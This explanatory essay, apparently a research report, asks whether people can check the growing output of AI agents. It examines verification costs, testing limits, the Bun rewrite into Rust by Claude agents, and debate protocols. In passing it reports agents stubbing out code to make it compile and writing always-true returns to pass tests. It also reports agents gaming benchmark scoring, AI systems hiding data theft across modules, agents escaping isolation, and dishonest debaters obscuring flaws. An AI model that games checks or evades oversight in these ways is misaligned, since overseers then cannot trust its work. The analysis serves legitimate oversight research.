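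Halving the effort needed to check each item has the same effect as doubling the number of reviewers. Automating more of the checking also limits the loss when output later grows. If machines did 60% of the checking, the checked share would start at 80% and fall to 70% when output doubled, a loss of 10 points instead of 20.

An assessor who hears that a company has checked 60% of its work should find out whether that means 60% of the items or 60% of the checking. Gan describes φ as a fraction of items. But if automated tests do a fifth of the checking on every item, and people do the other four-fifths on half the items, the company has done 60% of the checking but fully checked only 50% of the items. The other half have passed the automated tests, but nobody has looked at them.

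Gan acknowledges that the formula also leaves out how often unchecked items are faulty, how reviewers divide their attention, and whether an institution records the problems they find. It therefore produces the same result whether or not reviewers read the most dangerous code first.

The formula treats *V* as fixed when output rises, though an institution may be able to find more reviewers. Gan finds that reviews at ICLR, a machine learning conference, have kept pace with submissions at about four per paper since 2021. But reviews have become shorter since 2022, and reviewers less confident. The conference may have kept up partly by accepting a less thorough check. On the third view, this would not reduce the effort of checking, which is defined as the effort needed to reach a *stated* confidence.

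### Why checking may fall behind

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* contains a model in which checking falls further behind as computing power grows. The model ranks the economy's tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate, and gives the task at position *i* two costs:

- cost to automate = *i* / *K*
- cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

*K* is computing power combined with the knowledge that AI systems can reuse, *w* is the wage of the people who verify the work, and *S* is their experience. *t* is how long the truth about an outcome takes to emerge, which can be milliseconds for a mistake that stops a program from compiling or years for an investment in a start-up. In the model, a long wait is expensive even if the review itself is short, because whoever approved the work remains responsible for errors that have not yet surfaced.

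Companies give a task to AI agents when automating it costs less than the human wage. People can afford to verify the task when doing so costs less than a budget, *B*, the most anyone will pay to verify that task. The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that meet the first condition minus the share that meet the second. The *verifiable share* is the share of tasks that meet both.

Suppose that agents can do 70% of tasks cheaply, and people can afford to verify 60%. The measurability gap is only 10 points, but the two groups of tasks may not overlap much. If only 35% of tasks are in both groups, half of the tasks that agents take over go unverified. In the model, the danger comes from these unverified tasks, and the gap is only a rough measure of it.

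Several results follow mathematically from the definitions. As *K* grows, the share of tasks agents can do cheaply approaches 100%. The verifiable share can't exceed the share people can afford to verify, so human checking eventually becomes the only limit. Liability rules that raise *B* and monitoring tools that shorten *t* would each relax this limit. In the model, people also gain experience by working or practising and lose it at a constant rate. In the long run, halving the time they spend on both would halve their experience, which would double the cost to verify if wages stayed the same.

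The two cost formulas are assumptions. The model takes the wage, the budget and the growth of *K* as given, and assumes that people do less of the work themselves as agents take over more tasks. It contains no measurements of verification costs. The paper considers letting AI do the verifying, which would get cheaper as computing power grows, but assumes a heavy penalty because the verifying AI would share blind spots with the AI it checks.

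The most important assumption is that computing power makes work easier to produce but no easier for people to check. If so, the gap between producing and checking is almost certain to widen. The paper does give protein structures and mathematical proofs as examples of work that is easy to check. How far its forecast comes true therefore depends on how many tasks lack an easy check, which we can't learn from the model.

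The model's main condition doesn't depend on volume, because the cost to verify and the budget both apply to a task of a given kind. If agents did 64 times as much of the same work, the verifiable share wouldn't change, but the checked share in Gan's formula would fall. The paper deals with volume separately. It argues that someone who can judge one agent's output faces "a throughput constraint, not a cognitive one" when there are a hundred agents, and that reviewers will have to resort to sampling. An assessor needs to know both whether a kind of work is worth the cost of checking and whether the available people can check all of it.

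The gaps still differ in this model. The paper distinguishes tasks that people could verify only by exceeding the budget, such as auditing every line of a massive codebase, from tasks that nobody could verify at any price. As on the cost view, a larger budget would help only with the first kind, and the second would need another way to check.

### A cheap check on a huge computation

An assessor can sometimes check an answer without redoing the work, and the check can take far less computation. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices produces a third. If both have 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, the answer has 100 million entries, each the sum of 10,000 products, so the ordinary method takes a trillion multiplications. An assessor who receives a claimed answer could repeat them all, but in the late 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a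 much faster test.

Alexandrova and Lei (2013) explain how it works in *CSE525*, a set of university lecture notes. The two matrices are *A* and *B*, and the claimed answer is *C*.

1. Toss a coin 10,000 times to make a list, *r*, of zeros and ones.
2. Multiply *B* by *r*, then multiply *A* by the result.
3. Multiply *C* by *r*.
4. If the two final lists differ, *C* is wrong. If they match, repeat the test with new coin tosses.

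Each trial involves multiplying a matrix by a list three times. Each of these products takes 100 million multiplications, so a trial takes 300 million. Twenty trials take 6 billion, which is 0.6% of the trillion needed to redo the work.

A small example shows why the test finds errors. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but suppose that *C* has 23 in place of 22. If the coins give (0, 1), the test compares (22, 50) with (23, 50) and finds the error. If they give (1, 0), it compares (19, 43) with itself and misses the error. Of the four equally likely results, only (0, 1) and (1, 1) expose the error.

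The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If an entry in *C* is wrong, we can treat the coin for its column as the last one tossed. Whatever the other coins show, the errors in that entry's row can cancel out for at most one of the last coin's two outcomes. A wrong answer therefore passes a single trial at most half the time. It passes 20 independent trials with probability at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

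Random sampling would do far worse, because a small sample usually misses a single wrong entry, whereas every trial of Freivalds's test combines all the entries. The test also works against a system that is trying to hide an error. Its guarantee holds for any wrong answer, provided that the assessor makes the test's random choices after the system has committed to its answer.

Some methods multiply matrices faster than the ordinary one, but they are complicated and carry large overheads, according to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh. In *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2024) call it a longstanding challenge to remove even part of the randomness from the test while keeping it faster than multiplication. The faster test therefore depends on accepting a tiny chance of error, which matters little to an assessor who was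 only aiming for a certain level of confidence.

Reading 100 million numbers at one a second would take more than three years without a break, and the reader would learn almost nothing about whether they were right. A computer the assessor trusts can run the test in seconds. So the same output can be far too large to check by one method but not by another.

The test relies on an exact specification, that *C* must equal *A* times *B*. It cannot show whether these were the right matrices to multiply. It also depends on the special structure of matrix multiplication, and nobody has a comparable test for whether a code change leaves a safety monitor working. Proof checkers can check mathematical arguments in a similarly mechanical way, but most of what AI agents produce is neither a matrix nor a formal proof.

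### Whether checking is easier than producing

The third view would be good news for assessors if checking usually took little effort. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, Leike (2023) argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains. We can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He also cites NP, a large class of problems in computer science whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some of these solutions are much harder to find.

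This last example proves less than it seems to, because problems belong to NP only if their solutions are quick to check. Outside NP, checking a solution can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running, because a single instruction to print "hello" is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it halts.

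However, this compares the easiest program to write with the hardest programs to check. A customer who wants a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour isn't obvious and ask for a simpler one. The customer can also ask for evidence. Suppose a supplier multiplies two 300-digit prime numbers and hands over the product. Nobody knows a practical way to confirm from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors, but if the supplier includes the two primes, a computer can confirm it almost at once. A safety case likewise requires the developer to supply the evidence.

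Asking for something simpler helps less against a deceptive supplier, because a program can look obviously harmless when it isn't. Computer security already has this problem, because an attacker needs only one flaw, so a reviewer has to rule out flaws everywhere. Reviewers can often confirm a particular flaw quickly once someone points it out. Leike relies on this in his example of a codebase too large for people to evaluate reliably, where a second AI model would point out possible bugs for them to confirm. But an assessor usually needs to know that no serious fault remains, which confirming individual bugs doesn't show. Checking that takes much more work than checking a claim that a certain line is wrong.

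Leike also thinks that academic research is easier to evaluate than to produce, including research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Otherwise, he says, researchers would struggle to communicate good ideas, because evaluating a colleague's idea would be at least as hard as coming up with it. This is a good argument about human colleagues, who are mostly trying to be right. But Leike raises the objection that AI would have an incentive to make proposals that look good but contain flaws people would struggle to find. He also admits that it is hard to know which tasks people can evaluate reliably, even with AI help.

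In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives examples of tasks that are easier to check than to do and of tasks that are not, rather than defending a general rule. A Sudoku puzzle is much easier to check than to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it. Checking the facts in an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

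These comparisons also depend on what the assessor wants to know. Wei says any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see whether the photos load, but not whether the site is leaking private messages.

Wei points out that preparation can make checking easier. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a competition problem, and a good set of tests saves a reviewer from reading code line by line. A larger volume of output can then help the assessor, because the same preparation can be used on many items. If a set of tests takes 100 hours to write and saves an hour on every item, writing it for one item wastes time, but after 100 items it has saved as much time as it took. A company with 10,000 similar code changes has much more reason to write such tests than a company with a single unusual one.

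Even where checking is easier than producing, reviewers may not keep up, because the classical claim compares two tasks done by the same worker. Suppose an engineer takes ten hours to write a code change and one hour to check it. One reviewer can then keep up with ten engineers. If an AI agent can write the same change in six minutes, it produces enough work for ten reviewers. A person can still check the change ten times faster than they could write it, but reviewers fall behind because they check ten times more slowly than the agent writes.

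The classical claim becomes useful again when machines can do the checking too. In Freivalds's test, the same computer could do both jobs, so a company with enough computing power to multiply the matrices has more than enough to check the answer. The cost view's difficulty with growth disappears in such cases, because more computing power speeds up checking as well as production.

Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If he is right, AI output should grow fastest where checks are fast and automatic. But a model that learned to program on problems with ready-made tests will also write code that nobody has written tests for.

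### Research that is cheap or expensive to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay on automating alignment research, sorts research by how people evaluate it. What he calls "number go up" research has a clear numerical measure of success, such as how accurately a model predicts text. A company that only wanted to know which of 10,000 attempts scored best could compare them without anyone reading them.

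Most empirical science is harder to evaluate. Reviewers have to decide whether an experiment was well designed, how to interpret it, and whether the interpretation fits the other evidence. Carlsmith thinks people have a fairly strong record of doing this, because they can test predictions by experiment and check some of the reasoning mathematically. Evaluation is harder where these methods are less available. Neuroscientists, for example, have limited access to the brain, and economists often can't run controlled experiments. Experiments can also be expensive. Carlsmith warns that computing costs could rise quickly if safety researchers had to compare different ways of training a model from the beginning.

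He is most worried about conceptual research, such as philosophy and speculation about the future, where reviewers can only think about a claim and argue over it, and often still disagree after a very long time. If two careful groups disagree about a yes-or-no claim after years of study, at least one of them is wrong, so years of study don't guarantee a correct verdict. The cost of checking may then be infinite even when an ordinary person wrote the argument and the reviewers can follow every sentence.

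This supports the third view, since an assessor can face something very like an ability gap even when no system is superhuman. Intelligence still matters, because a more capable system may find errors or arguments that reviewers can't recognise. But intelligence alone is a poor guide to how much work checking takes. For example, a matrix product that no person could calculate by hand is easy to check, while a short philosophical essay may not be.

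Safety cases combine the different kinds of research. In the hacking example, anyone with the logs can check the test scores, but judging what they imply about real attacks is much harder. Carlsmith regards safety cases as at least partly conceptual because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate judgement of risk. An assessor could therefore check most of the evidence easily and still need a lot of effort to evaluate the central argument.

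Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that this can improve. He suggests automating empirical research first, then using it to develop and test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. He also notes that conceptual research might be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't require waiting for experiments to finish. If the plan worked, some output that now looks impossible to check with any amount of effort would become checkable, and its volume would then determine whether an assessor had the resources to check it.

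The table below gives an example for each combination of volume and checking cost, assuming a review budget of 2,000 hours. Both examples on the right exceed the budget, but a company could check all the essays by hiring 15 times as many reviewers.

| | Cheap to check | Expensive to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Low volume** | One product of two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices. A computer can test it in seconds. | One new training method that no engineer can follow. No number of hours is enough. |
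| **High volume** | A million completed Sudoku puzzles. A short program can check them all. | 10,000 essays that each need three hours of fact-checking. Reviewers can cover about 7% of them. |

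## The view that assurance never rested on reading

The fourth view is that assurance never depended on checking every item. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that in a large organisation's codebase neither the AI agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system, and that reviewers were scarce before agents began writing code. Some of the codebases she discusses run to tens of millions of lines. One person reading 200 to 400 lines an hour for twenty hours a week would need 24 to 48 years to read ten million lines.

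Engineers have vouched for systems of this size anyway, by relying on other evidence:

- They test the system, comparing what it does with what it should do.
- They control the process, so that every change goes through the same steps and leaves a record.
- They contain failures, for instance by adding a separate device that shuts a machine down when something goes wrong.
- They keep an operating record of how often the system fails in use, often after releasing it to a few users first.

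On this view, an unread AI codebase is nothing new, and the share of code left unread is the wrong measure of assurance. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, argues that requiring a human to read every line would limit agents to the speed of human review. He would match the evidence for a change to its risk. A dangerous change might need automated analysis, tests, security checks and a trial release, while a change to the documentation would need far less.

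On this view, the two gaps also look more alike, which is reassuring. A test works as well on code that nobody could understand as on code that nobody read, as long as someone knows what the result should be.

### Moving Bun to a new language

Bun is a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its developers originally wrote most of it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and small mistakes kept causing crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many of these mistakes before it turns source code into something a machine can run.

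In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code into Rust. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude Fable 5. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once while he supervised. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. He estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

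The translation added just over a million lines. Reading them at 200 to 400 lines an hour would have taken 2,500 to 5,000 hours, but the whole project lasted 264 hours.

Sumner relied mainly on tests. Bun's developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs, so the same tests could check either version. On Linux, the 60,624 tests contained nearly 1.4 million individual checks. He merged the new code only after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. Two other copies of Claude also examined each change, without seeing the reasoning behind it and with instructions to assume that it was wrong.

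When the agents kept making the same mistake, Sumner corrected their instructions instead of the code. At one point he asked them to get everything to compile, and they began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain it, and the problem stopped within hours.

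He also read the guide the agents followed, and "a lot of the code" side by side with the original. But even reading 400 lines an hour without sleep, he could have covered only about a tenth of the new code in 11 days.

### Faults that got past the tests

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions (faults that the old version did not have), and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one place, a line that checked for errors also did necessary work. Zig always ran that line, but Rust leaves such checks out of the finished product, so the work was no longer done. The debugging version still included the check and behaved correctly.

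Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had filled in. A comment beside it marked the value as temporary until a later phase, but nobody replaced it. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. A human reader might well have spotted the comment, but only a test with more than 270,272 such names would have failed.

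The new version also built up a record in use. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had included it since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his copy. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change. The database company Prisma ran the same script on both versions. The old version's memory use passed 900 megabytes after about 96 repetitions, while the new version's peaked at roughly 118 megabytes over 4,096 repetitions.

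But such a record covers only the features that people used. The first stable release in Rust came out on 20 August, and Bun's notes for the next version list at least 14 faults as new in that release. One of them made some network requests time out too early. It isn't clear how many came from the translation, because the release also added many new features (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026, *Bun 1.4*).

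Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, raises a more basic objection. He questions whether tests that had let through so many faults in the old code were good enough to justify approving a million lines that nobody had reviewed. Neither he nor Sumner is neutral; Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun's team.

The objection is right about faults that the two versions share. The tests are good evidence only that the new version behaves like the old one in the situations they cover. Rust's compiler is better evidence that Bun now has fewer memory faults, because it checks every line outside sections marked "unsafe". Sumner puts those sections at about 27,000 of 780,000 lines. People could read them in 68 to 135 hours, although a mistake in the surrounding code can still make an unsafe section fail.

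An assessor also has to know that nobody has weakened the tests. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports that unnamed critics complained that someone had altered some tests so that the new version would pass. Sumner says his team skipped and deleted none, which leaves open whether it changed any. A change can be legitimate. For example, one test expected Bun to give an error on data nested 25,000 levels deep, and the new version failed it because it could handle the data. But somebody has to look at an altered test to know whether the change was justified.

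Above all, the agents had a working program to copy, so almost every question about what the new code should do already had an agreed answer. A company that asks its agents for a new training method has no older version to compare it with. If nobody understands the method, nobody may be able to write tests for it either, and the ability gap would again make the output hard to assure.

### Rules against human review

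StrongDM, a security software company, has gone further than Sumner. Under the rules McCarthy (2026) sets out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, humans on the company's AI team must not write or review code. They instead specify what the software should do and correct the system as a whole.

Ordinary tests were not enough to replace review. The agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returns "true", which passes a narrow test. An agent with access to the tests can also rewrite them to suit its code. The team therefore wrote scenarios, each describing a user carrying out a complete task, and often stored them outside the codebase. The team measures "satisfaction", the share of all runs through these scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. A language model can judge this. The team also built imitations of services its software depends on, such as Slack and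 Google Docs, so that it could run thousands of scenarios an hour and try out failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

Keeping the scenarios away from the agents removes an easy way to cheat. However, satisfaction is an average, and a single failure can be enough to breach security. If 2,997 of 3,000 runs go well, satisfaction is 99.9%, but an intruder could exploit any of the three failures. Attackers search for such failures deliberately, so their rarity in ordinary use gives little protection. McCarthy gives no figures for how often the finished software fails.

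Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that rules like these invert how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't prepared for this. Someone who approves a code change normally claims to know what is in it. If nobody is allowed to read the code, a regulator can hold someone responsible for choosing the scenarios or releasing the product, but not for knowing what the code does.

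### How much testing a claim needs

Even excellent tests support only a limited claim. Suppose a system fails at random, at an average rate of *p* times an hour. The chance that it runs for *T* hours without failing is e^(−*pT*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, we need a trial long enough that a system failing at rate *p* would have only a 5% chance of finishing it without a failure. Setting e^(−*pT*) equal to 0.05 gives *T* = (ln 20)/*p*, or about 3/*p*. By the same rule, an assessor who finds no faults in 3,000 randomly chosen items can claim, with the same confidence, a fault rate below about one in 1,000.

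| Failure rate to rule out | Trial with one copy | Trial with 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 years | 12 days |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 340,000 years | 340 years |

These are the times needed if no failure occurs. A single failure raises the requirement from about 3/*p* to 4.7/*p*.

The rate in the last row is roughly the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued from calculations of this kind that nobody can establish such a low rate by testing. They also considered having separate teams write versions of a program that vote on each answer. Calculating the failure rate under voting involves assuming that the versions fail independently, and experiments cannot confirm that assumption at such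 low failure rates.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If we start with no strong expectations, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. They also concluded that evidence of good engineering practice helps, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

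In Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case, the objective is a yearly chance of disaster below one in ten million. Showing this by testing alone would take 30 million years of trial, which no company could do, whether or not people had read the code.

The rule also assumes that the trial resembles real use, that someone notices every failure, and that the software stays the same. AI agents make the last assumption especially hard to meet. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counts 15,800 commits (saved changes) to Bun by a single bot in one month, or about one every three minutes. Not all of them would have reached users, but if every change restarted the trial, no version would last long enough for anyone to learn much about it. In practice, engineers carry over most of the old record because they judge that a change is too small to matter, and they can't judge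 that unless somebody knows what changed.

### Knowing who built it, and how

Since testing could not support the strongest claims, engineers also relied on knowing how a system was built. An assessor could ask who wrote each part, whether they were qualified, whether someone else had tested it, and how the team's earlier products had performed. The older methods did rest partly on reading. In Fagan's inspections at IBM, for example, four people studied the same code. No one person had read the whole system, but each part had at least one human author, who could usually explain it.

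Some of this carries over to agents, and some of it works better with them. A company can log everything an agent does, which it could hardly do with its engineers. It can also change how every agent works by editing one set of instructions, as Sumner did.

Independence is harder to get. A separate tester is useful because two people tend to make different mistakes, but copies of one model may share a misunderstanding. As Bhati asks, if one model writes a change and another approves it, "what independent evidence remains?" He cites Chen and colleagues, who found that agents wrote tests about as often on tasks they failed as on tasks they solved. Many of these tests mostly displayed what the program was doing and included few checks on whether it was right.

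A builder's track record is also worth less when the builder is a model that the company will replace within months. Assessors have usually been able to assume that engineers, even if sometimes careless, were trying to make the product work. But Bhati reports that in SWE-Marathon, a set of very long programming tasks, researchers saw agents gaming the scoring in 13.8% of runs. Selsam's worry about models that recognise tests applies here too.

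### Moderate targets

Defenders of the fourth view can reply that very little software has to meet the standard for airliners. With 1,000 machines, a developer can show in an afternoon that a tool crashes less than once in 1,000 hours. If a million people each run a popular program for an hour a day, three days without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in a million hours. At that rate, the billion-hour claim would still take about eight years to support.

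This works for a program like Bun, where a crash is usually a nuisance that users will report, but it works much less well for a dangerous system, because the people supplying the operating record would be exposed to the danger.

Containment can make a demanding target practical to verify. Suppose a company can accept one dangerous failure in every million uses. Testing for this directly would take three million uses without a failure. Now suppose the main system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and a separate shut-off fails at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If their failures are independent, both will fail together only about once in a million uses, and about 3,000 trials of each without a failure would be enough. The shut-off can also be small, and a person can read all of a 2,000-line shut-off in 5 to 10 hours, however large the main system is.

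The assessor would still have to show that the main system and the shut-off fail independently. They might not if the same agents wrote both from the same mistaken description, or if the main system could reach the shut-off and disable it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped their isolation, so an assessor would need evidence that the containment holds against the system inside it.

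## Whether checking every part checks the whole

On the cost view, reviewers can divide the work, and twice the output takes twice as many reviewers. This works only if the whole is sound whenever each part is. Otherwise, anyone who reads one part at a time will miss some faults, however many reviewers the company hires.

### A thousand steps

Some work, such as a long calculation, is right only if every step is right. If reviewers check 1,000 steps and are 99.9% sure of each one, the chance that all of them are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, assuming errors are independent.

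More labour can fix this. If a second round of reviewers catches nine in ten of the remaining errors, each step is 99.99% likely to be right, and the whole is about 90% likely to be right. A third equally good round raises that to 99%. So errors that only accumulate fit the cost view, as long as later reviewers don't miss the same errors as earlier ones.

The answer changes if the errors are related. If the steps are either all right or all wrong, perhaps because they rely on the same formula, the whole is 99.9% likely to be right. But if exactly one of the 1,000 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, the whole is certainly wrong even though each step is still 99.9% likely to be right. So if an assessor knows only that each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that the whole is right could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%.

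### Faults between parts

Parts that are each correct can also fail when combined. For example, one module of a program might save a safety monitor's records in a temporary folder and send them to the safety team every ten minutes, while another empties that folder every five minutes to save disk space. A reviewer could check each module separately and find no mistake, but together the modules destroy at least half of the records.

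A program with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs that might interact like this. At a minute per pair, checking them would take 8,325 hours, or more than four working years. Doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so review would have to grow much faster than output. Some faults occur only when three modules interact, and there are about 166 million sets of three.

Most pairs of modules in a well-built program don't affect each other. Herbert Simon argued in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that complex systems tend to be "nearly decomposable", meaning that they consist of subsystems whose parts affect one another strongly and the rest of the system only weakly. If we sort the 1,000 modules into 100 groups of ten, and the groups into ten divisions of ten, a reviewer can check modules against others in their group, groups against others in their division,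 and divisions against each other. That makes 4,995 pairs, 1% of the original number. Checking them takes 83 hours at a minute each.

David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) showed how to build software this way. Each module hides a design decision, such as how it stores its data, behind an interface, which is the set of operations other modules can use. A reviewer can then check a module against its own interface and the interfaces it uses, without reading the other modules. When each module uses only a few others, twice as much code needs about twice as much checking, so reviewing more code takes only more labour.

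But this requires interfaces that state everything other modules rely on, which is difficult. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, points out that two engineers who follow the same specification will produce systems that behave differently in many ways, none of them wrong. If another module depends on behavior that the specification leaves open, replacing the code can break that module even though the new code meets the specification.

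The modules must also have no other way of affecting each other. The two in the monitor example might never call one another, but one could still affect the other through the folder they share.

Checking every part checks the whole only if the property being assessed carries over from the parts to the whole. A program can't send data over the network if none of its modules can. But a program that calls ten modules in turn may take two seconds even if each module answers within a fifth of a second. Whoever shows that the interfaces together achieve the system's purpose has to understand the whole design, though not necessarily every line. Justin Megawarne, a software consultant quoted in LeadDev's *You can’t verify all the AI-generated code* (2026), says that architecture is about "intellectual control".

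Simon and Parnas were not writing about a builder who wants to deceive. An AI system that wanted to steal a password could have one module load it into memory, another copy that memory into a log, and a third send the logs to an outside service, and each change might look routine. Boundaries between modules would protect an assessor more if a machine enforced them than if the design only described them.

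### Flaws that nobody can locate

Researchers have tried having AI systems look for faults so that people don't have to read every part. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human decides who wins. One debater challenges a step in the other's argument, the other breaks that step into smaller ones, and they repeat this until the human can judge the disputed step. If each round halves the part in dispute, an argument of a million steps takes only 20 rounds, so volume would hardly matter.

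Debate works only if the honest debater can find the faulty step. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes experiments in which people acted as debaters and judge on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong but in which neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, so it must have smaller factors, but the test doesn't find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has no such factors, and supports this by splitting the range of possible factors in two and claiming that neither half contains one. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false. But anyone who could always tell which one could factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way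 to do that.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble in a real debate, since the honest debater might be able to explain why failing to find a factor proves so little. They are more concerned that the trick works in general. In formal logic, the recipe is:

1. Start with a false claim, *F*, that you want the judge to accept.
2. Choose a statement, *A*, that nobody can settle and that is about as likely to be true as false.
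3. Defend *F* with two claims: that *A* is true, and that if *A* is true then so is *F*.
4. Defend each of those claims in the same way, using a new unsettled statement each time.

In step 3, either the claim that *A* is true or the claim that *F* follows from *A* must be false. Nobody knows which, because nobody knows whether *A* is true. After ten rounds the argument rests on 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, so a claim picked at random is true 99.9% of the time even though the argument as a whole is wrong.

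Barnes and Christiano report that they could build dishonest arguments of this sort for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge can't reject every long, complicated argument, because honest ones can be long and complicated too. Two of their honest arguments already had about 30 steps each with less than half written out. A dishonest debater can also attack an honest argument by insisting that it contains a mistake, without being able to say where. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees one debater say that a flaw is unlikely and the other say that it is likely. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, and so will almost every step in the dishonest one.

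They conclude that we can trust a large argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because the argument is not too large or because only many flaws together could overturn it.

In the physics arguments, a person could follow each step, and checking every step would reveal the flaw. The difficulty is therefore volume, and the cost view is right that enough reading would solve it. But the assessor can no longer hope to avoid most of that reading. Leike suggests that a second AI model could point out bugs for people to confirm, but this fails if that model can't find them either. Questioning the dishonest system may not help, because that system can't locate the flaw.

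### Making the prover find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to solve the problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by no longer requiring the critic to find the flaw. Their debaters are Alice, the prover, and Bob, the estimator.

1. Alice answers the question and splits her case into a few smaller claims.
2. Bob estimates how likely the claims are to be true, separately and in combination.
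3. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen claim until a human can judge what is left.

In each round, Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong. In every round before the last, his error is how far his estimate for a claim is from what his estimates for its parts imply. In the last round, it is how far his estimate is from the human's verdict.

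Suppose Alice offers ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while insisting that one of them is false, so he can still reject her conclusion. If Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. She can do better only if she knows something about which claim is false that Bob's estimates don't reflect.

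Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to code review. Alice writes a large code change and has to supply tests that together show it is likely to work. If the code fails in a way that neither of them can identify, Bob gives her claims low probabilities, and she can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. The producer has the burden of proof, as in a safety case.

The drawback is that Bob can also reject a correct argument if small doubts about its supporting claims create a large doubt about its conclusion. To guarantee that an honest Alice wins, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that her argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρ* × *ε* of being wrong, however the errors are related. A lower *ρ* means a more stable argument.

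The paper's example is the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works, when two-thirds of them do. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are flawed, so *ρ* is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. For an argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps, *ρ* is 1,000. If each step has a 0.1% chance of being flawed, the conclusion could have up to a 100% chance of being wrong, as in the obfuscated argument.

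An honest Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim in her argument correctly, and the human's final judgment must be reliable. Without stability, the method is still safe in that Bob can defeat a dishonest Alice on average, but it may be useless for questions whose only known arguments are fragile. Much ordinary code seems fragile in this way, since one wrong line can break a program. A company could make its case more stable by adding overlapping evidence, such as several tests of the same behaviour or a separate shut-off.

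These are mathematical results about what well-trained debaters could do, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave experiments with language models to future work. Their proof shows that a suitable Bob exists and needs little more computing power than Alice. But the procedure it uses to construct him requires the true answers, so nobody could run it, and training would have to find him some other way. The bound on his computation also grows very fast with the number of claims per round, containing a factor of 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which the last three of the paper's six authors found and corrected.

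### Codebases that nobody understands whole

No one person understands all of a codebase with tens of millions of lines, but it still matters a great deal whether each part has someone who understands it.

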